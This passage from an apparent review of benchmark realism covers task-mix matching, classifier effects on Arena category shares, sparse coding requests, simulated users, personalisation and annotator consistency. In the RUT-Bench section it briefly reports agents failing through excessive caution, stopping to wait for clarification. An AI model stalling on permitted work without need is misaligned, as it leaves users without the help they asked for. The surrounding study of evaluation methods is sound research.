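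The same researchers used their counts to select tasks for a new benchmark. They set a target number for each category, then repeatedly picked the session whose labels filled the largest shortfalls. The 300 sessions chosen this way were within 0.024 of real traffic on every set of labels. In a second round, they cut these to 129, removing trivial edits, simple lookups and requests that only involved setup. They tried to preserve the mix of categories in this round too, but the distances they published are for the 300 sessions.

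As with WildBench, the right mix of categories doesn't guarantee the right mix of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes measuring difficulty directly, with a distance that counts how many tasks would have to change in difficulty, and by how much, for the benchmark to match user demand. Unlike total variation, this distance treats replacing an easy task with a slightly harder one as a small change.

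Some evidence suggests that a different choice of tasks can change which models come out ahead. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,530 tasks built from recordings that developers had shared of their work at the command line, where people control a computer by typing instructions. Of the 1,280 distinct commands in these tasks, 91% never appear in Terminal-Bench, a test that experts wrote by hand. Terminal-Bench has only 241 tasks, which explains part of this gap.

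Across eight models, scores on 200 of the new tasks had a correlation of 0.20 with scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and their scores on the new tasks were fairly close together, between 49% and 62.5%. The recordings also aren't a fair sample of ordinary work. Chu and colleagues describe them as mostly pre-planned showcases, and people rarely publish recordings of routine tasks such as moving files.

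### Arena's published categories

Arena's votes come with a task mix of their own. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, gives these shares for prompts on its redesigned website, which had launched in late May:

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Multi-turn | 17.8% |
| Long queries | 13.5% |
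| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Maths | 6.9% |

LMArena counted only the first vote in each session so that one long session couldn't dominate. The shares add up to about 134% because the categories overlap. A long, difficult coding request, for instance, counts in three of them. The shares therefore shouldn't go directly into either distance formula, but they allow rough comparisons of one category at a time. LMArena's coding share is 25.8%, far above the roughly 4% in ChatGPT's logs, although LMArena's label covers any conversation that involves code.

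A category's share of prompts can change even when users don't. For example, the share of instruction-following prompts, which test whether a model can stick to specific instructions, dropped sharply. LMArena attributed most of the drop to replacing the language model that assigns the labels, a version of Meta's Llama 3, with DeepSeek-V3.

LMArena tested both classifiers on a small set of prompts. When the old classifier applied the label, it was right 56.6% of the time (its precision), and it found 88.6% of the prompts that deserved the label (its recall). The new classifier's precision was 88.6% and its recall 69.8%, so it applied the label wrongly less often but missed more of the prompts that deserved it.

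The measured share equals the true share multiplied by recall and divided by precision. If 20% of prompts truly belonged in the category, the measured share would be about 31% with the old classifier and about 16% with the new one, so changing the classifier alone would roughly halve it.

The same formula can be inverted to correct a published share. The new classifier's precision for hard prompts was 79.1% and its recall 59.9%, so the true share may be closer to 49% than to the published 37.3%. This assumes that the classifier does as well on live prompts as it did in the test. The estimate also depends on the judgments of four larger language models, because the test counted a label as correct if at least two of them chose it.

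### Finding what is missing

Comparing shares requires access to a suitable log. A more basic check is to list common uses of AI and see whether any benchmark covers them. Reweighting a benchmark's scores cannot make up for a kind of request that none of its tasks cover.

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) began with a survey of Danish workers and sorted the tasks for which ChatGPT could save the most time into six uses: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text or ideas, and finding information. They then checked these uses against the 100 most common work tasks in a dataset of more than four million Claude prompts. Those 100 tasks covered just over half of the use in the dataset. Of the use they covered, technical help was relevant to 65.1% and reviewing work to 58.9%, with many tasks counting as both.

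The benchmarks that AI companies reported for new models covered only technical help, finding information and summarising. A wider search found two tests of generating text, including Chatbot Arena's creative writing category. Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data.

Reviewing work is a common use that reportedly has no test, but the category is very broad and includes correcting errors in existing software, which SWE-bench tests directly. The gap is more convincing for tasks like commenting on the tone of an email. Visitors to Chatbot Arena could ask for such comments, but it didn't score them separately. The sorting also relied on two researchers' judgement, and the half of Claude use outside the top 100 tasks may well include needs that don't fit any of the six categories.

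*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) allows a much finer check. It is a search tool covering about 70,000 test items from more than 20 benchmark collections. The user describes a need in ordinary words, such as "writing functions in Go". A language model turns the description into three sample test questions, the system retrieves the items closest to them in meaning, and a judge model removes obviously irrelevant ones.

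The researchers then varied one detail at a time. A judge model rated 86.7% of the retrieved items as relevant for writing functions in Python, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. The percentages varied less for stories, from 75.9% for fantasy to 51.7% for historical fiction. A company whose programmers work in Go should therefore put little trust in a general "coding" score. These percentages describe search results, not shares of any benchmark, and a poor search could make a well-covered use look neglected. Diddee and colleagues repeated the test with a simple keyword search and saw the same pattern, which makes it less likely that a poor search explains the results.

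Relevance is hard to judge. Ten specialists in language technology made 4,260 ratings of retrieved items, and their agreement was only slightly to modestly better than chance, mostly because they distinguished "relevant" from "partially relevant" differently. On one group of searches, the judge model also gave much higher ratings than the specialists did, averaging 0.88 against their 0.58.

A benchmark's makers can't assume that collecting everything on a topic will measure what users need, because some of the items may test the wrong skill. A search for the Hindu religion returned both multiple-choice questions about Hindu gods and items in which a model had to continue a how-to article on learning about ancient Hinduism. Some of the best models on the multiple-choice questions were nearly the worst at continuing the article.

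### Asking practitioners

People who do a job can point out differences that labels would not reveal. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) held a day-long workshop with 23 people who worked in journalism or taught it. Beforehand, they used a survey to find out which tasks and values mattered most to test. Small groups then discussed six uses, including summarising and fact-checking, and six values, including accuracy and transparency.

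Summarising turned out to be more than one task, because length and appeal matter a good deal in a summary for readers, while bias and the attribution of sources matter more in one that a reporter needs for research. A comparison of topic, intent and form might label the two requests identically, although a good answer to one could be a poor answer to the other. Some participants hoped for a single standard benchmark for the industry, but many preferred a guide to building their own.

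The researchers made a prototype of such a guide, with three worked examples that journalists can run and adapt. Each starts from a published news story and the data behind it, such as reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on dating and chat apps. It then tests whether a model can extract the same information that reporters extracted by hand. The tasks are realistic because reporters did them for their stories, and the reporters' decisions serve as the correct answers.

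The method has its own selection problems. The organisers invited people who already had experience with AI tools, so the workshop can't show what other journalists need. All three examples cover information extraction, where reporters had already published carefully checked data. The researchers asked participants for internal data on other uses, such as summarising. Some organisations were willing to share it for research, but none agreed to release it for a public benchmark.

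## Testing whether tidy requests overstate performance

A benchmark can match the topics users ask about, in the same proportions, and still contain much tidier requests than users type. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. A model labelled what each message asked for without seeing the rest of the conversation. It labelled 31.5% of messages "other", at least some of them because they made no sense on their own.

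Most of these sessions took several turns. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Users therefore often supplied missing details by correcting the result. A single-turn benchmark doesn't allow such corrections, so its makers usually put everything the model needs into the opening request.

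The exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The programmers chose to install a logging tool called Entire and publish the logs with their code, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool's own code repository.

### Holding the task fixed

If models do worse on messy requests, that could be because people send messy requests for harder tasks. Comparing different requests from a log can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues found that all nine models scored lower on the longest quarter of requests, with a median of 6,217 bytes (roughly a thousand words), than on the shortest quarter, with a median of 96 bytes. The drop was 0.7 points out of 10 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.4 for the weakest model. This doesn't show that leaving out details helps, because the long requests probably asked for more work.

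A controlled test uses two requests for the same task, one tidy and one worded as a user might put it. The same model attempts both with the same tools, time limit and check for success. The difference in success rates, averaged over many tasks and repeated runs, is how much tidy requests overstate performance.

In preference benchmarks, the judge should know the user's full aim in both conditions, even when the model sees only a short request. A judge who sees only "fix my cover letter" will accept many different answers, most of which they would reject if they knew that the applicant was changing careers and had a one-page limit. The missing information then lowers the judge's standard as well as the quality of the answer, so the drop in quality may not show up in the score.

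### Sparse requests in RealSWE

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) ran this test on coding agents. They started from an earlier version of SWE-chat with just over 6,000 sessions and kept only the first message of each. After removing small talk, text from other tools and pasted model output, they had 718 real requests. They compared these with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, all of which began as reported issues.

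GPT-5.4 classified the information in each text. A bug report could include the observed failure, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the failure, details of the software environment, and other material such as links and dates. A feature request could include the feature itself, the motivation for it, and other material. Of the real requests, 88% contained only the failure or feature, with or without other material, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

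Some of the real requests were long, though. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four coding benchmarks. A programmer can paste a page of error messages without saying what should have happened.

The researchers built the test from the 403 benchmark problems that contained every kind of information. GPT-5.4 assigned each sentence to a category, then rewrote the text in the casual style of the real requests, leaving code and error messages unchanged. A judge model checked the results, and the researchers dropped 22 problems, which left 381 "task families". Every version within a family describes the same task and has the same reference solution.

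For the main comparison, each model attempted the original problems and one sparse version of each. About three-quarters of the sparse versions described only the failure or feature, and the rest added other material, as in SWE-chat. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Original problems | Sparse requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 |
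| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 |

All seven models did worse on the sparse requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average, or about a seventh of their original scores. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on features.

The ranking changed much less. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, passing DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, while the other models kept their order. Its new lead over Qwen is half a point, smaller than the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between these two models shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but the scores in the table imply a shift of only 1.5. The evidence that tidy requests inflate scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they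 mislead people about which model is better. Still, MiMo costs about 6.5 cents per task and Qwen about 16, so even a tie could change someone's choice.

### Which information mattered

The researchers also tested four of the models on versions that differed in only one respect. When they kept all the information and changed only the style, success on bug fixes didn't change on average, and success on features fell by 1.8 points. None of these style effects was statistically significant. This suggests most of the loss on sparse requests came from missing information, not from casual wording or damage done in rewriting.

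Kim and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time. For bug fixes, removing the other material, the environment details and the steps to reproduce the failure lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, and this drop was significant for all four models. For features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model. They suggest that motivation matters less because a feature request already describes what the software should do.

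Only about 5% of real requests stated the desired behaviour or motivation, so a user reporting a crash could gain more from adding "it should return an empty list" than from describing their computer. Benchmark makers can't make their requests realistic just by shortening them, because the effect depends on what they cut.

### Reading the 6.4-point fall

Keeping the grading fixed causes a problem when the sparse version of a request omits behaviour that the grading requires. Suppose the original issue specifies an empty list as the correct output, and the sparse version mentions only that the program crashes. An agent that replaces the crash with a clear error message has arguably done what the user asked, but would fail a test that requires an empty list. This probably explains some of the drop in scores when the desired behaviour is removed from the request.

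In practice, the user could reply "no, return an empty list" and have the right result a minute later. The agents in RealSWE couldn't ask questions, and nobody could correct them. The 6.4 points therefore estimate the loss on a first attempt, and the loss by the end of a real session may be much smaller. Users would still need extra turns, which a success rate doesn't measure.

The requests are also artificial. Two people checked 100 samples from each stage of the process, and the judge model's judgments mostly matched theirs, so the rewriting seems to have preserved the meaning. But somebody wrote the original issue for strangers, and a model then cut most of it. A programmer who sends one line may know that the task is easy, or that the agent can see the relevant file. If people write more when a task is hard, the test contains too many hard tasks with sparse requests.

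The choice of problems probably also enlarges the gap. Kim and colleagues could use only problems that contained every kind of information, and a typical SWE-bench problem contains less that could be removed. They did check that their 381 tasks were not easier or smaller than the ones they left out.

The tests also left out the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, which may be better at working out what a user wants. The seven results don't show whether they are, because the better models tested lost more points but a similar proportion of their scores.

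### Using real sessions directly

Building a benchmark from users' own requests avoids artificial wording, but researchers then need a way to score the answers. For *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted programs to do the scoring. They started with 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files and run commands.

For each session they selected, the researchers rebuilt the files the agent would need and wrote a program to check the result, for example by testing whether a new file had the right contents. They discarded tasks whose starting conditions they couldn't rebuild and tasks that required subjective judgement. This left 281 tasks, about one for every 270 sessions. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of them.

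This filtering preserved the broad mix of tasks fairly well. Lv and colleagues found a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.05 for task type, number of turns, tools available and tool calls. A separate comparison in the same paper shows a weaker match, with a total variation distance of 0.27 from the same sessions. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a total variation distance of 0.27 means that about a quarter of the tasks would have to change category to match the sessions. That comparison presumably uses finer categories. SWE-bench's total variation distance was 0.80, so RealClawBench is still much closer to these employees' work.

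Building RealClawBench changed the requests more than the mix of tasks. The researchers rewrote each request as a standalone instruction, filling in whatever the user had left to the earlier conversation. In the benchmark, 92% of instructions state a constraint such as a file path, a format or a limit, compared with 42% in SWE-bench. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that real requests gave less detail than SWE-bench problems. OpenClaw's users may be unusually explicit, but the rewriting probably explains some of the difference. If so, RealClawBench has a realistic mix of tasks, but its instructions are more complete than the requests users actually write.

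K-Bench takes the opposite approach. It leaves users' opening requests unchanged and includes requests that no program could check. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions at random and kept the 178 that all nine models ran to completion, so they lost far less of the original mix. The drawback is that the scores depend heavily on the judge. The strictest judge model rated 22.2% of the answers fully successful, while the most lenient rated 48.9% that way.

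The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order but disagreed about first place. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was both a judge and a contestant, ranked itself first, while the other two judges preferred Claude Opus 5. K-Bench is therefore useful for comparing most of the models on real requests, but it can't show how often any of them does acceptable work.

A company with its own logs could write programs to check responses to the requests that allow it, have human experts or judge models grade the rest, and publish the two sets of results separately.

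### Awkward users

In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the clean test to several kinds of difficult user behaviour. Their benchmark, RUT-Bench, has 234 tasks in which a model uses software tools in areas such as travel, healthcare and finance. Each task has one version with a cooperative user and six with a difficult one, all written by language models. In every version, the model succeeds only if it takes the necessary actions in a valid order and produces the right final result. The table gives the average success rates of five proprietary models.

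| How the user behaves | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cooperates and gives clear instructions | 42.9% |
| Switches between goals | 39.3% |
| Is impatient or hostile | 38.1% |
| Adds irrelevant information | 35.9% |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7% |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 31.8% |
| Leaves out essential details | 23.5% |

As in RealSWE, missing information hurt performance much more than tone did. But the language models had written the user's messages in advance, so an agent that asked "which doctor do you mean?" apparently couldn't get a proper reply. Yang and colleagues describe many failures as excessive caution, where the agent stopped and waited for the user to clarify, but that may be the right choice before changing someone's medical appointment.

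The overall scores also give awkward users too much weight. They average all seven versions equally, so 86% of the test involves an awkward user. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 WildChat conversations, only 22.6% fit any awkward category. If 22.6% of the test's users were awkward, split equally among the six kinds, the five models would average about 40.8%, two points below their score with cooperative users. The published average of 35.0% is eight points below. Even if all of those awkward users left out essential details, the loss would be only about four points.

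WildChat may not be the right guide here, since its users were mostly talking to a chatbot and not directing tools. The 22.6% and the 88% of coding requests that gave little beyond the problem count different things, because a request can omit its motivation and still contain everything the model strictly needs. Publishing the score for each kind of user lets readers weight the scores to suit their own users.

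### Simulated users

If an agent can ask questions during a test, someone has to answer them. Replaying a logged conversation doesn't provide those answers, because the user's later messages respond to what the original model said. Many benchmarks therefore use a second language model as a simulated user and give it a description of what the user wants.

In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent handles customer service for simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and a program checks whether it has made the right changes to a database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people, who worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%.

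The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. They tended to give all their details at once and to stay polite when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A benchmark with many turns can therefore still have idealised users.

Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed. Some habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 0–100 scale. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or play characters had the opposite problem, with success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to realism.

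The choice of simulator can change scores as much as the effects researchers want to measure. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues kept the same agent and changed the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%, a bigger change than the average fall in RealSWE.

Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the shop tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The agent averaged 45.2% with American participants, but the differences at some levels were larger and went in both directions. It succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated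 success rate of 60%.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look harder than they are and moderate ones look easier. Chance may explain part of this, because they defined the hardest tasks as those that failed in all five simulated runs. Some of those tasks would have failed by chance and would do better on any new attempt.

Simulation also hid differences between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A benchmark with one simulated customer would give both groups the same score.

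People in both studies were role-playing from written instructions, so they may have been more patient than customers who had actually lost a parcel. The results also come from customer service, and coding or medical conversations could differ. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and a range of difficulty. If the models rank differently with people than with simulators, the simulated result shouldn't be taken to represent real users.

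Reading simulated conversations one at a time is a weaker check. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that conversations can each be plausible and still differ from real ones as a group, for instance if every simulated customer is equally polite. It compares simulated and real users as groups, using about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of chatbot use.

### Fresh sessions and logged-in users

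Even a request copied word for word may not get the answer the user would have seen. Most benchmarks send each prompt to a model without any information about the user, while ChatGPT and Gemini can draw on saved details or past activity. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

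When asked for company recommendations, the models suggested Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in users' accounts. Answers to each of the nine recommendation requests were more varied in the accounts.

Good recommendations should depend on the person, so variety isn't necessarily a fault here. It is more worrying on questions with one right answer. On one medical exam question, users between them received all four possible answers. The researchers chose exam questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this result doesn't show how common the problem is.

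Memory may not be the only cause, because a chatbot's own website can add instructions or tools that the API leaves out. Wang and colleagues tested personal context separately by putting invented user profiles or old WildChat conversations before 514 exam questions and sending them through the API. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with this added context than in any of its ordinary runs. For the two models, the variation between simulated users was similar in size to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

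Both models are now old, and newer systems may use personal information better. Benchmark designers could test this by sending consenting users' requests to newer models with and without their saved details, then asking each user which answer is better.

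## Choosing annotators and checking that their answers are preferences

Even a benchmark with realistic requests needs someone to judge the answers. The judge could be the person who made the request, a paid worker or an expert in the subject, and the choice affects which mistakes get into the score. People will also usually pick a winner when asked to, even if they have no real preference.

### What each kind of annotator can know

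The person who made a request knows what they wanted the answer for, which is hard for anyone else to work out. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The model had used details about their lives to write only one answer in each pair. A judge model that could see the same details predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. The automatic judges in the study also chose the personalised answer much more often than people did.

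People often ask about things they don't know, so the person who asked a question may overlook factual errors in the answers, as some Chatbot Arena voters apparently did. The effect can be small, though. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, voters agreed with PhD students 72% of the time, excluding ties, while the PhD students agreed with one another 77% of the time.

A benchmark's makers can recruit paid workers from a particular group, give them written rules and have them judge the same pair twice. But workers who judge other people's requests, as OpenAI's contractors did, have to guess what those people wanted. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), outside annotators agreed with each other only 40% of the time on prompts tailored to a particular user. The sample was tiny and the stated uncertainty is 43 points, so the number means little. It is still plausible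 that annotators disagreed because they had to keep track of someone else's constraints and apply tastes they might not share.

Domain experts are the best people to catch a wrong drug dose or a misread contract, but they may want a different kind of answer than the public does. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that health professionals asked chatbots about surgery and patient care, while other people asked about sleep, exercise and skin conditions. A doctor might prefer an answer that a patient couldn't follow. For a public benchmark, it makes sense to ask the people who made the requests which answer helps them more, and to have experts check the facts separately.

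### Recruitment, instructions and forced choices

Some projects pay people to write their own requests and judge the answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research. They matched samples of about 300 people each in the United States and Britain to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. In other countries, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. Even so, all the participants spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

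Volunteers can be much less varied. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) describes a Danish survey advertised mostly on channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals. The volunteers' descriptions of themselves suggested a bias towards young men who worked in AI. The French government's model-comparison site also relies on people who choose to take part, so *compar:IA* (2026) warns readers to treat the site's ranking as indicative.

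Instructions affect both what people ask and how they judge. PRISM's participants had two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. The free conversations included more requests for recipes and travel advice, and the controversial ones were more often about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. The ranking of the models changed too. The model zephyr-7b did well in the controversial conversations but not in the free ones, while claude-2 did the opposite.

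Rewording the judging rules can affect how much annotators agree, even when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered annotators' agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task hadn't changed.

Another problem is that a forced choice hides how many people saw no difference. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, Prolific's leaderboard, which lets people declare a tie. People declared ties in 10% of votes on the overall winner, but in 65% of votes on trust, ethics and safety.

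Suppose that 65 out of 100 people see no difference in trustworthiness, 25 prefer model A and 10 prefer model B. If people can vote for a tie, A wins 71% of the remaining votes. If there is no tie option and the 65 choose at random, A's share falls to about 58%. If the 65 all pick the longer answer and B wrote it, B wins by 75 votes to 25.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations may not record preferences. They focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train models on people's judgments, but they apply the argument to evaluation as well. They draw on decades of survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that many people asked the same political question months apart gave close to random answers.

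Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer of this kind a non-attitude, where the person has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which someone forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A constructed preference carries some information but may change with the context. A measurement artefact comes from the questionnaire or from a misunderstanding of the task. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

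They propose several checks for telling these apart:

| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question again later | A non-attitude |
| Ask it in different words | A constructed preference |
| Reverse the order of the answers | The annotator settled for whichever answer came first or last |
| Ask several questions about the same value | The annotator has no settled position on it |

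None of these checks detects annotators who each answer consistently but understand the question differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will pass. Researchers would have to ask the annotators what they thought the word meant.

Few public datasets contain repeated questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated nearly identical material. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of 1 to 100. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs.

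They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

We can't estimate how common non-attitudes are from these 44 cases, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The labels also depend partly on the researchers' view of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. PRISM's participants rated up to four opening answers side by side, so a rater may have sensibly given a plain greeting 100 next to three bad replies and 10 next to three warmer ones.

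The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This is good evidence that wording can greatly affect ratings, but three pairs are too few to show how often it does.

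Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's abstract, this filtering also moved mean ratings by more than 13 points. But in the detailed results, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much.

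It isn't clear that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale, so filtering could favour harsh raters over careful ones. Close majorities also flip easily, so the 18.6% needs comparing with the effect of removing the same number of people at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the data.

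### Clear differences produce steadier answers

Ghafouri and colleagues largely accept the objection that choosing between a good answer and a bad one is much easier than rating harm. They expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better, and are more worried about vague or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

The memory study supports them. Ten of its participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their own comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some people may have switched to "about the same" without reversing their choice. But the participants were judging answers to their own questions, which should be about as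 favourable a setting as a benchmark can offer.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants about two years later. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This was an easy test, since people tend to agree with themselves when they can see what they said. In a harder test, participants both rated and ranked four models after talking to them. Their ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

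Random mistakes do limited damage to a ranking. If model A should win 60% of comparisons and voters pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, A will still win 56%, so with enough votes it will still rank higher. Mistakes that favour a particular kind of answer are more serious, because collecting more votes doesn't remove them. At the top of a leaderboard, where models are nearly level, many votes are probably "slightly better" judgments, which people have trouble repeating.

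### Telling noise from real disagreement

Two annotators who disagree may want different things, or one of them may have made a mistake. To find out which, researchers need to know how often annotators give the same answer when asked the same question again.

Suppose that everyone has exactly the same tastes but picks the wrong answer 20% of the time. Two people will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

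0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

One person judging the same pair twice would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, which happens to match the memory study. A 68% agreement rate between people would then be no evidence that their tastes differ. If people agreed with themselves 90% of the time and with others 68%, most of the disagreement between people would come from differences in taste.

A ranking can also hide real disagreement. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In another, people have ten different rankings, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every head-to-head result is the same in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry model produces the same leaderboard. Its top three include everyone's favourite in the second population but are the three worst models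 for 40% of the first.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure such differences by ranking models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. They compared each user's ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.43 when the rankings were based on Elo ratings and 0.04 when they were based on Bradley–Terry ratings. The researchers concluded that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

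These users cast too few votes to support that conclusion. They averaged 59 queries across 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. Bradley–Terry can rank a model first because it won its only comparison. Elo starts every model at the same rating and, in this study, moved it by at most 32 points per vote, so a single result distorts its ranking less. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it may instead be more sensitive to the small number of votes.

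Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero. A fairer test would simulate 115 users who all share the average preferences, give each the same number of votes and see how low the correlations fall. They did predict users' ratings from the users' topics and writing style with 12% to 35% less error than the average ranking gave. But they chose the prediction model's design using the same 18 users they tested it on, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

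PRISM-X offers better evidence on how much individual taste matters. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained one model on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also adapted to each participant. Participants choosing among four opening answers picked the adapted model's 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5% and the original model's 22.0%. Most of the gain over the original model came from shared preferences. The adapted model had limited data on each person, though, so a better method might find larger individual differences.

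### How far rankings differ between groups

In the largest regional shifts among PRISM's 21 models, llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa, and Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also found that random samples of 100 people gave noticeably different results, so some of the regional shifts are probably chance.

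In the census-matched American sample, the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others. Choosing one model for everyone would therefore leave many people without their favourite, even if the ranking were perfectly accurate.

For HUMAINE, a much larger study, Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The researchers estimated an overall strength for each of 28 models, plus an adjustment for each group. They used a statistical method that shrinks these adjustments towards zero unless the votes clearly support them, which makes chance differences less likely to look real.

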